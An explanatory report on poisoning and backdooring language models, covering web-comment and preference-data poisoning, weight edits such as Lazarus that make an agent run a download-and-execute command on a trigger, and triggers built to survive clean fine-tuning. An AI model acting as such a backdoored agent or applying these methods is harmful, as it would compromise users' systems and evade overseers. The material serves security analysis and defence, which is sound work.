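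The researchers made no malicious edits and served no poisoned images. They also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains against two image datasets, and found none. Six of the ten datasets they examined then adopted checks that detect whether a file has changed since it was collected. But these attacks depended on knowing exactly which pages a dataset would include, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, where most of the text comes from general crawls of the web.

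Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), studied that larger part. Their attacker posts comments on other people's websites with automated tools and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. They followed the comments through the steps that turn web pages into training data. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced real comments with their own text in copies of such pages, 71.9% of the insertions survived the extraction of plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters for length, repetition, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

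$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

That number includes all the pages that have no comments. An attacker whose software skips those would need to post on only about 6,300 pages, if the other two rates hold. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. In a larger sample, only 23% of the pages with a comment system appeared to accept comments without an account. They also tested the filters of only one open dataset, Dolma 3, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. It seems that a determined outsider could get text into some training sets, though the cost is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten in either direction.

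But nobody has shown that 250 pages with a poisoned comment would plant a backdoor. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words and sat in pages about something else, whereas the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used were mostly poison and averaged 1,680 tokens.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which can remove some of the poison. Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase pages that contained four kinds of poison. Random characters, similar to the payload Souly and colleagues used, survived in 1.2% of documents. In examples meant to teach a jailbreak, the harmful answer survived in 70%, but the trigger string survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against rare strings, but presumably a poor one against a trigger that is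 part of the text's meaning, such as the name of a drug.

Advertisements did not work for the attacker. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because browsers load an advertisement's content separately from the page.

They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival, a form of poisoning that needs no trigger. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% without poisoning. Ordinary instruction tuning then reduced the difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

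### Instruction data from contractors

Someone who writes examples for supervised fine-tuning doesn't need to get them past the crawler and its filters. The datasets are also small enough that a few dozen examples make up a noticeable share. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, considered a contractor who can add examples but has no other access to the training. Their poisoned examples paired harmful requests ending in a chosen word with the one-word answer "Sure". An equal number of harmful requests without the word were paired with refusals, which again provided the contrast.

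After fine-tuning, two Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters often answered new harmful requests with "Sure" followed by the harmful content, even though none of the training answers contained such content. About 50 poisoned examples were enough whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000, and the attack success rate reached about 80%. The trigger could be a common word such as "make". GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure", but it usually stopped there. Saying "Sure" seems to make a model more likely to comply, but what it writes next depends on how firmly its earlier training taught it to refuse.

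A filter that searches the answers for harmful text would pass all of these examples, but a person who read the requests and answers together would see that the dataset teaches a model to agree to something harmful, and would probably object. Poisoned medical examples could be harder for a reviewer to spot, because a chest pain note labelled "routine" might be a mistake or a defensible judgement, and reviewers expect some of both.

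### Preference data

People who compare answers have less control over the training data than people who write answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack in which a malicious rater writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The rater aims to make the model obey any harmful request containing the word.

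The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, reduced its accuracy at preferring the safer answer when the trigger was present from about 75% to 44%. Getting the backdoor into the language model required poisoning ten times as many, around 5%, for models of both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, and the attacker can't choose or score them. The backdoor therefore takes hold only if the model produces harmful answers to triggered prompts often enough for the corrupted reward model to reinforce them.

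Rando and Tramèr suspected that the share of poisoned data matters more here than the number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, two passes over data with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeats the same prompts instead of adding new ones. Nobody seems to have tested this stage the way Souly and colleagues tested the others, by holding the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while the clean data grows.

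DPO uses no reward model and trains directly on the attacker's preferred answers, which might make it easier to poison, but the results are mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative attitude to AI. Both models learned to rank the attacker's answer higher in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts one expressed the attitude 30% of the time and the other only 7%. Learning to rank such answers higher evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will write them.

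Ordinary users can also supply preference data when a company trains on their votes. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker asks a model to toss a coin and state a true or a false claim depending on the result, then upvotes the false one. The attacker uses a coin toss because the model has to write the false claim itself, but the vote would teach it little if it wrote the claim every time. A few hundred such votes could make a model repeat invented facts or write insecure code in other conversations without any trigger, so this is poisoning rather than a backdoor. The attack worked under DPO and under a related method that uses single votes instead of pairs.

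Developers could discard suspicious comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) proposes calculating, before training, how much damage each comparison would do if someone had reversed it, then removing the $K$ most influential ones or giving them less weight. The method places a mathematical limit on how far an attacker can bias the training, but only if the attacker reversed no more than $K$ labels, and the developer has to guess $K$.

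## Planting a backdoor in weights that others download

An attacker who publishes a finished model can test the backdoor before release and start again if the trigger fails, whereas someone who poisons data that another organisation trains on usually can't check whether the backdoor works. The harder part for the publisher is distribution, because the backdoor harms nobody until someone downloads the model and uses it.

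### Altered models, adapters and prompts

The most direct route is to take a good open-weight model, train it on a mix of clean and triggered examples, and upload the result as an improved version. Kurita and colleagues did this with BERT in 2020. Newer attacks target agents, which are models that run commands and operate other software for a user. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these attacks, *Sleeper Cell* and *Kerkoporta*. Both combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to plant the backdoor.

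An attacker can also publish only an adapter, such as a LoRA file. The victim downloads the base model from its real developer and applies the attacker's adapter to it. Checking the base model won't reveal the backdoor, which is in the adapter. A hospital might combine two adapters from authors it knows nothing about, one to handle medical abbreviations and one to format letters, and either could contain a backdoor.

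A shared prompt can also contain a backdoor. Some people share *soft prompts*, which are lists of trained vectors that the software puts in front of the user's text. Anyone reading an ordinary text prompt can spot an instruction to label certain patients routine, but nobody can read the vectors in a soft prompt. The model's own weights stay exactly as the developer released them. Researchers have tried poisoned soft prompts on medical image models.

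### From correcting facts to planting backdoors

Training a model changes a great many weights slightly. Weight editing instead calculates a change to a few of them, and it began as a way to correct single facts without retraining. The usual targets are the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of what a model knows. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ in such a layer turns the vector $k_*$, which stands for "the Eiffel Tower", into a vector that leads the model to say "Paris". An editor who wants a different vector $v_*$ to come out can replace $W$ with

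$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top, \qquad \text{where } u^\top k_* = 1.$$

Multiplying out gives $W'k_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other input $k$, the output shifts by $(v_* - Wk_*)$ times $u^\top k$, so the editor picks a $u$ that makes $u^\top k$ close to zero for ordinary inputs. Meng and colleagues published an edit of this form, called a rank-one update, in 2022.

*BadEdit* (2024) treated a backdoor as one more fact to edit, so in the formula $k_*$ stands for the trigger and $v_*$ leads to the payload. Later methods, including *JailbreakEdit* and *SteerEdit*, push the model towards obeying any harmful request that contains the trigger, instead of towards one fixed answer. Zeng and colleagues point out that fact editing loses exact control over the wording as the payload gets longer. This hardly matters for a label such as "routine", but it matters a lot for a computer command, which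 one wrong character can stop from running.

### Lazarus

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, got around this weakness by giving each token of the payload its own neuron. They call the method Lazarus. It applies to the last feed-forward layer, where each neuron has three weight vectors, $g$, $u$ and $d$. When the layer receives an input vector $h$, the neuron's activation is

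$$a(h) = \mathrm{silu}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron adds $a(h)\,d$ to the vector from which the model picks its next token. So $g$ and $u$ determine when the neuron acts, and $d$ determines which tokens it makes more likely.

In the basic version of the attack, $g$ and $u$ are equal, and their direction gives a positive score just after the trigger and a strongly negative one on ordinary text. A score of 10 gives an activation of about 100, while a score of −10 gives about 0.005, so the neuron has almost no effect on ordinary text. The vector $d$ points towards the first token of the payload. A second neuron responds to the trigger followed by that first token and produces the second token, and so on until the command is complete.

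Overwriting a neuron destroys whatever it did before, so the attacker needs neurons that the model can work without. An 8-billion-parameter model has over 12,000 neurons in its last feed-forward layer, and many contribute very little. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen ones, the next-token probabilities changed by an average of about 2% at most. They call such neurons *dormant*, meaning that the model's predictions change little without them. News reports describe them as rarely active, which is close to this definition but not the same.

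The table gives results for two open-weight models. The payload was a harmless command that prints a short message. The attack success rate is the share of recorded agent sessions containing the trigger in which the model predicted the whole command.

| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used to fit the edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
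| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Seven neurons have 21 weight vectors in total. Each vector has around 4,000 numbers, which is typical for a model of this size, so together they make up about one in 100,000 of the model's weights. A change this small would fit easily into a LoRA file, so an adapter's small size does not rule out a backdoor.

The edit didn't produce the payload in any of the 2,169 recordings without the trigger. That is a good result for the attacker, though the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700. The trigger in these tests was a string that appeared naturally in roughly half of the agent sessions. A real attacker would want a much rarer one, because common triggers are easy to discover.

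The version of Lazarus that calculates the edit directly needs no retraining, though several news reports say this of Lazarus in general. In some settings, that version badly disturbed the model's ordinary output. Zeng and colleagues fixed this with a few hundred steps of training on the edited weights alone. The figures in the table come from this refined version, which needs far less computing power than normal fine-tuning. After the extra training, the edited Qwen model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, the difference could easily be chance, and a buyer would be unlikely to notice it.

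### How close this comes to a working attack

The researchers measured the success rates on recordings, giving the model the correct beginning of the payload at each step and checking whether it predicted the next token. A model that passes every step will produce the whole command if it always picks its most likely token, but agents often pick tokens with some randomness. Zeng and colleagues list tests in which triggered models act freely as future work. There has been at least one live demonstration, described in TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. Nemotron, with ten neurons changed, worked normally on a faulty web server for three turns. The server then returned an ordinary "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

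A short payload is enough because the script can be any length. What the script can do depends on the agent's permissions, so if the agent can read passwords and access the internet, the script can too.

But the attacker doesn't control the software around the model, and each agent program accepts commands only in its own format. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit to work across several formats, it succeeded 75% of the time with one program and 26% with another, though the training had included both formats. With a third program, whose format was not in the training, it succeeded 40% of the time. An attacker who publishes a model would have to accept rates like these or guess which program the victims use.

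Clinical text would also be harder because Lazarus writes one fixed sequence of tokens. That might be enough for the invented triage model, since "routine" is a token or two, but a believable false summary has to fit the particular patient. The fact-editing methods or ordinary training would probably work better for false summaries. Zeng and colleagues tested no medical models.

The attack needs little expertise. The central idea came from an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, in February 2026, after one of the researchers asked it whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. The attacker does need write access, meaning the ability to change the stored weights before somebody uses them.

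### Who can change the weights

The original developer has write access to a model's weights, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model and uploads an altered copy. Many people run copies that others have compressed to fit on cheaper hardware, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Zeng and colleagues also count the developer's employees among those with write access, so models that a company keeps to itself are also at risk. Microsoft adds that attackers could gain access through stolen accounts, development pipelines and storage systems, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. For example, an attacker could alter a model that a hospital fine-tuned itself and left on a poorly protected server.

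Organisations often don't know whose weights they are running. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten developed the model with some government funding and launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

Some checks can detect changes made to a model after its release. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it verifies model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. If the code for DoorDash's copy matches the one the developer published, nobody has altered the file on the way. But the check can't reveal a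 backdoor that was already in the file when the developer calculated the code. Digital signatures have the same limit, because they show only who signed a model and whether it has changed since then. Comparing the weights with those of the original model can expose a later edit, but only if the original is clean.

### The argument over Chinese models

In the United States, public debate about exposure has mostly focused on Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use these models. The investigation covered DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in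 US systems*, and Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot. All three companies told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

Open-weight models are widely used, though how widely is hard to measure. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures leave out companies that run the models on their own computers.

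Only one part of the chairmen's security argument concerns backdoors. They warn that the models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and that companies can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on without disclosing its origin. Both warnings are reasonable, and both would apply to an altered copy of an American model. Two of the three models that Zeng and colleagues edited came from NVIDIA and Google. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen propose banning Chinese models from federal contract work. A ban would reduce the risk from Chinese developers but would not protect against a stranger who uploads an altered version of Google's model.

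Other parts of the case are about different dangers. The chairmen describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks didn't need to be running the model themselves for this to happen. The chairmen also draw on a September 2026 advisory from three US security agencies. If this is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), it is about copying American models by training on their answers, which has no bearing on whether the copies contain a backdoor.

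Evidence of an actual backdoor is much weaker than the language suggests. When the inquiry began, John Moolenaar, one of the chairmen, said that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but the Business Standard article that quotes him, *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, gives no example. In July, *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) said that US officials were examining the models for possible back doors, but reported no finding. Uren calls the chairmen's discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and says that any AI system may have flaws that are hard to detect. The chairmen's report has a classified annex, so the government may know more than it has published.

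The most suggestive public observation comes from the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which mentions tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. If the effect is real, the user's identity works like a trigger and the insecure code like a payload. But a backdoor is deliberate, and a model that learned from censored training data to treat certain groups as suspect might also give them worse help without anyone intending it. Telling the two apart would probably require access to the training data or to the people who chose it.

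A backdoor in a model's weights works the same way on any server. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. This is a good answer to the worry that a company's data will end up in China, but it doesn't address backdoors.

### Whether anyone has done it

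Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Zeng and colleagues do not describe a confirmed case of someone using a backdoored language model against the people relying on it, and neither do the news reports on their work and on the House inquiry, but such an attack may still have happened.

The closest example of a backdoor planted in downloadable weights is a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security. It used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, state one particular falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face. The model still did as well as before on standard benchmarks, which showed that an altered model can get onto a public site and look normal there. But Mithril intended the demonstration as a warning, and the edit was closer to untriggered poisoning, since the model would tell the same falsehood to anyone who raised the subject. People also find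 malicious pickle files on such sites, but these are ordinary malware and not evidence of backdoors in the weights.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He accepts that the research justifies preparation, but thinks "sleeper agent" is a theatrical name for a supply-chain attack. He complains that Microsoft recommends AI agents as auditors without giving detection or false-alarm rates. The paper gives both, but only for edits made with Lazarus, so he is right that they don't show how well a scanner would work against an attacker who tries to avoid it.

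An obvious reply to the lack of cases is that a well-made backdoor would leave few reports. How much this reply is worth depends on how likely an attack would be to come to light. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that at least one attack has taken place, and let $d$ be the probability that such an attack would have become public. If nothing has become public, the probability of an attack falls to

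$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an attack has happened, and that only one attack in ten would come to light, should lower that estimate to 47% if none has been reported. The lack of reports is then almost no evidence that an attack hasn't happened. If eight in ten would come to light, the estimate should fall to 17%.

The second figure seems closer for a backdoor that runs commands on many people's computers. Each activation can leave traces in command logs and network records, and the altered weights stay on the victims' disks, where investigators can examine them. If every activation had a 1% chance of leading someone back to the model, 300 activations would have a 95% chance of exposing it, while five would have only a 5% chance. A backdoor that occasionally mislabels a patient leaves even less evidence, because a wrong label looks like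 any other mistake by the model and gives a doctor no reason to suspect the weights. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread attacks on agents, but poor evidence against a few narrow attacks or a backdoor whose trigger date has not yet arrived.

Attackers may also have had little reason to plant backdoors. A model that only wrote text gave them no direct way into a computer. Agents with access to files and passwords can provide one, but they have come into wide use only recently, so the past record is a weak guide to future attacks. Even now, a criminal who has broken into a hospital's servers and can rewrite its model can probably steal the patient records directly. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who can reach the hospital only by posting a model on a public download page.

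## Why fine-tuning on clean data may not erase a backdoor

A hospital that downloads a backdoored model will usually fine-tune it on its own records before using it, but this may not remove the backdoor. Suppose the hypothetical triage model labels urgent patients routine whenever a note contains an odd two-word phrase, and the hospital trains it on 10,000 correctly labelled notes without that phrase. Training corrects only the mistakes the model makes on those notes, and without the phrase it never makes the planted mistake. The link between the phrase and the wrong label weakens only if changes made for other reasons happen to disturb the weights it depends on.

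An everyday trigger such as "this pleasant man" will appear in some of the hospital's own correctly labelled notes, which contradict the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning should therefore work better against triggers that already occur in the adopter's data than against rare strings.

### What one step of clean training does

Kurita and colleagues worked out the basic arithmetic in 2020. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on clean examples, $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on triggered examples, and $\eta$ the learning rate. One step of clean training then changes the triggered loss by approximately

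$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c = -\eta\,\lVert g_b\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert\cos\phi .$$

The last factor is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which runs from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both gradients have length 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, a similarity of −0.3 raises the triggered loss by 0.012 and weakens the backdoor. A similarity of zero leaves the backdoor unchanged, and a similarity of 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.024, so the hospital's own training strengthens the backdoor.

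Fine-tuning on clean data is less likely to remove a backdoor if its trigger words are rare. A language model stores a separate vector, called an embedding, for each token, and a token that never appears in the clean data produces no gradient for its own embedding. Kurita and colleagues took advantage of this by giving their trigger words the average embedding of ten words typical of positive reviews, which later training would hardly change. While planting the backdoor, they also penalised negative values of $g_b \cdot g_c$, the dot product of the backdoor and clean-data gradients. Because of this penalty, their attack still worked when they had only a different collection of film reviews from the one used for fine-tuning. Without it, the success rate in that test was 14.5%. Ordinary backdoors planted with Yelp or Amazon reviews survived completely even without the penalty.

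The formula leaves out terms that depend on the square of the learning rate, and these probably matter a lot. A well-planted backdoor has a triggered loss close to its minimum, where $g_b$ is nearly zero and the formula predicts almost no change. But any large enough movement from there in a direction the backdoor depends on will raise the triggered loss. This may be why backdoors tend to fade under clean training even though no example in the data trains against them, and why bigger steps weaken them more.

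Experiments with the learning rate fit this explanation. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 65%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about two points. They suggest that a learning rate just below the point where training becomes unstable could be an effective defence. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, tested a model with 124 million parameters that does its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. After 25 passes over clean data, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time at low learning rates. At a higher rate, it worked between 0% and 69% of the time, depending on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

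### Persistence as a ratio

Persistence is a backdoor's success rate after clean training divided by its success rate before. It lets researchers compare backdoors that start out at different strengths. The ratio is useful when the backdoor works nearly every time at the start, but it can mislead in either direction when the backdoor starts out weak. For example, a backdoor that works on 10% of triggered inputs both before and after training has a perfect persistence of 1, although it was never much use to the attacker.

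The ratio can also be well above zero when clean training has completely removed the backdoor. The invented triage model labels about 8% of urgent patients routine by ordinary error. If a weak backdoor raises this to 16% and clean training brings it back to 8%, the ratio is 0.5, even though the backdoor is gone. Subtracting the 8% from both rates before dividing gives the correct ratio, zero. For the strong backdoor that fell from 95% to 57%, the same correction changes the ratio only from 0.60 to 0.56. The ratio is also imprecise in small tests. With 100 triggered inputs and a true success rate of about 53% both before and after clean training, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 0.75 to 1.3.

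### Triggers chosen to survive

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, an attack that searches for a trigger that clean training will reinforce. Most attackers would instead pick a trigger and plant it, hoping it survives. P-Trojan compares the gradient from a clean example with the gradient from the same example with the trigger and the attacker's answer, then replaces tokens in the trigger to make the two gradients more similar. The attacker then plants the backdoor through ordinary training on poisoned examples. If the gradients stay similar, each step of the victim's fine-tuning that improves the model on its normal task also lowers the loss on the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. Kurita and colleagues had pursued the same aim by keeping the trigger fixed and adjusting the weights.

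The backdoor made a film-review classifier refuse to answer. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, a simple trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The P-Trojan trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

These two results suggest that similarity matters, but they don't fit the simple formula very well. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have strengthened the simple backdoor slightly. Cui and colleagues measured similarity at the outputs of the final layer, which takes much less computation than comparing gradients for all the weights but may give a different result. The similarity can also change during training.

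They also derive an upper limit on the triggered loss after fine-tuning. If $\Delta$ is the size of the total change in the weights, the limit is

$$\text{loss before} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,\Delta\, G\cos\phi ,$$

where $\beta$ describes how sharply the loss can curve, $G$ limits the length of the gradients, and $v$ converts between the final layer and the weights. They conclude that perfectly aligned gradients would keep the loss from rising at all. That follows only while $\Delta$ is below $2vG/\beta$, because beyond that point the squared term is larger. Even a perfectly aligned trigger therefore has no guarantee against long or aggressive fine-tuning.

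The main experiments had two rounds of clean training. The first was a clean-up on film reviews with correct answers, which is the worst case for the attacker because it covers the task the backdoor targets. The second trained the model on mathematics and programming. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest model tested.

| Backdoor | At release | After clean-up | After training on other tasks |
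|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger of rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Trigger optimised for immediate effect | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit, which edits the weights directly | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple trigger is a poor comparison here because it never worked well in this model. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, where it started at 87%, it still fell to 4% after the clean-up. The second row is a fairer test because the attacker also searched for a good trigger, but only for one that would work at release. That trigger started level with P-Trojan but fell to 4%. Its partial recovery to 17% suggests that the clean-up had suppressed some of the backdoor without removing it.

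The persistence ratio can hide a low success rate. BadEdit's reported persistence after the clean-up is 100%, the same as P-Trojan's, although BadEdit works only about half the time. Cui and colleagues give no success rate for an unedited model. If BadEdit's payload was one of the two sentiment labels, an unedited model might produce it for about half the reviews anyway, and the steady success rate of 52% to 54% would not be evidence of a durable backdoor. Edited backdoors may well be durable, but this experiment is a weak test of that.

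After both rounds, the P-Trojan model solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor, a gap that a careful buyer would notice. The gap may have had more to do with the order of the rounds than with the backdoor, because when the researchers reversed the order, the model solved 58% and the backdoor still worked 98% of the time.

### Keeping an old skill keeps the backdoor

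Training a model on new tasks often makes it worse at old ones. To prevent this, people use replay, which mixes some of the old data into the new. Cui and colleagues replayed 2,000 clean film reviews during the second round of training, and the results in the table depend on this. Without replay, P-Trojan's success rate fell from 100% to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model preserved both its accuracy on film reviews and the backdoor, but the model then solved only about 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% under replay.

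We would expect this from gradient similarity. If the same updates strengthen both the backdoor and an ordinary skill, anything that maintains the skill will also help maintain the backdoor. A hospital training its triage model to handle discharge letters as well would sensibly keep some triage notes in the training data, but this could preserve a backdoor of this kind.

All these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and P-Trojan looks less impressive in the one test on a larger model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, adapted it to a coding agent with 7 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the P-Trojan backdoor worked on 52% of triggered inputs, compared with 40% for an ordinary trigger. Each test used 100 inputs, so chance could explain some or even all of the 12-point gap. The agent also had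 to issue an exact command, which is harder than repeating a stock refusal, so model size may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

### How much clean training is enough

Ordinary backdoors in these coding agents weakened considerably but did not disappear. In their main experiments, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked every time, then trained the agents for 3,000 steps on 5,000 recordings of successful programming work. The attack success rate fell to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Before this training, they had measured how far the clean gradient pointed along the backdoor's gradient across the weights. The value was negative in all three models, so the drops in attack success are what the formula predicts.

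Zhan and colleagues also found that a backdoor's strength at release affects how well it survives clean fine-tuning. Of two backdoors that work on every test input, the one with the lower triggered loss can absorb more disturbance before the payload stops appearing. They made versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in triggered loss but had roughly the same gradient overlap. After clean fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time and the strongest up to 95%. An attacker can therefore infer fairly little from a 100% success rate at release about how long the backdoor will last.

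More training on the same data hardly helped. Another 3,100 steps on the original recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 further steps left it at 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 recordings that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2%. The original recordings probably had little effect because the model already fit them, so the gradients were small and the weights barely changed. But the new recordings were of failed attempts, and training on them lasted longer, so we can't tell whether novelty made the difference. The researchers also didn't establish that the model was still good at programming afterwards.

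Other kinds of backdoor also fade only partly. Wen and colleagues found this with their length trigger, and Souly and colleagues found it with their language-switching backdoor under clean pretraining. A fall in the attack's success rate from 100% to 20% is an improvement for a hospital, but an attacker who can trigger the backdoor repeatedly may need it to work only once.

### Why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning

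Many organisations use LoRA instead of training all the weights, and this makes a backdoor more likely to survive. If $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the frozen original matrix and $\Delta W$ is the trained update, the finished layer uses

$$W' = W_{\text{pre}} + s\,\Delta W, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r}.$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can use, and $\alpha$ is a number the user picks. Full fine-tuning can change the weights that produce the payload, but LoRA leaves them unchanged, so its update has to counteract the backdoor.

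Earlier researchers mostly attributed LoRA's failure to erase backdoors to the low rank of its updates. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that the size and direction of the update matter more. They measure size by the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector. In every layer of the BERT and RoBERTa models they examined, this value was far smaller for the LoRA update than for the original weights.

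They then ask how large $s$ would have to be for the update to win. Their answer assumes a linear classifier, which multiplies the input by a single weight matrix to get a score for each label. For a triggered input, the score of the correct label minus the score of the attacker's label is, apart from a constant positive factor, at least

$$-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + s\,\rho_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_{\Delta}.$$

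The first term is the pull of the backdoor and the second is the pull of the update. The correct label wins if the total is positive, which is certain when $s$ is greater than

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $s^*$ is the scaling above which the update is sure to overcome the backdoor.
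- $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is how strongly the original weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's label, as a fraction of the strongest push possible for weights of that size.
- $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is how strongly the update pushes an ordinary input towards the correct label, on the same kind of scale, minus the most that adding the trigger could weaken this push. It has to be positive for the result to hold.
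- $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the update before scaling.

Suppose $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is 0.3, $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.2, and the original weights have a largest singular value ten times that of the update. These numbers are invented, but they show the scale of the problem:

$$s^* = \frac{0.3}{0.2}\times 10 = 15.$$

A common choice is $\alpha = 16$ with $r = 8$, which gives a scaling of only 2. If the update were as large as the original weights, the threshold would be 1.5 and this scaling would be enough. If the trigger weakened the update's effect enough to lower $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ to 0.05, the threshold would rise to 60.

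The threshold is a sufficient condition, so a backdoor may also fail below it. The proof also has a small gap. Luong and Chen assume that the backdoor's pull is at least $\rho_{\text{bd}}$, but the argument needs it to be at most that, so it works only if the pull is exactly $\rho_{\text{bd}}$. A more serious limit is that a language model has many layers with non-linear steps between them. The formula explains why LoRA is weak against backdoors, but a hospital couldn't use it to calculate a safe setting, especially since measuring $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ requires the trigger.

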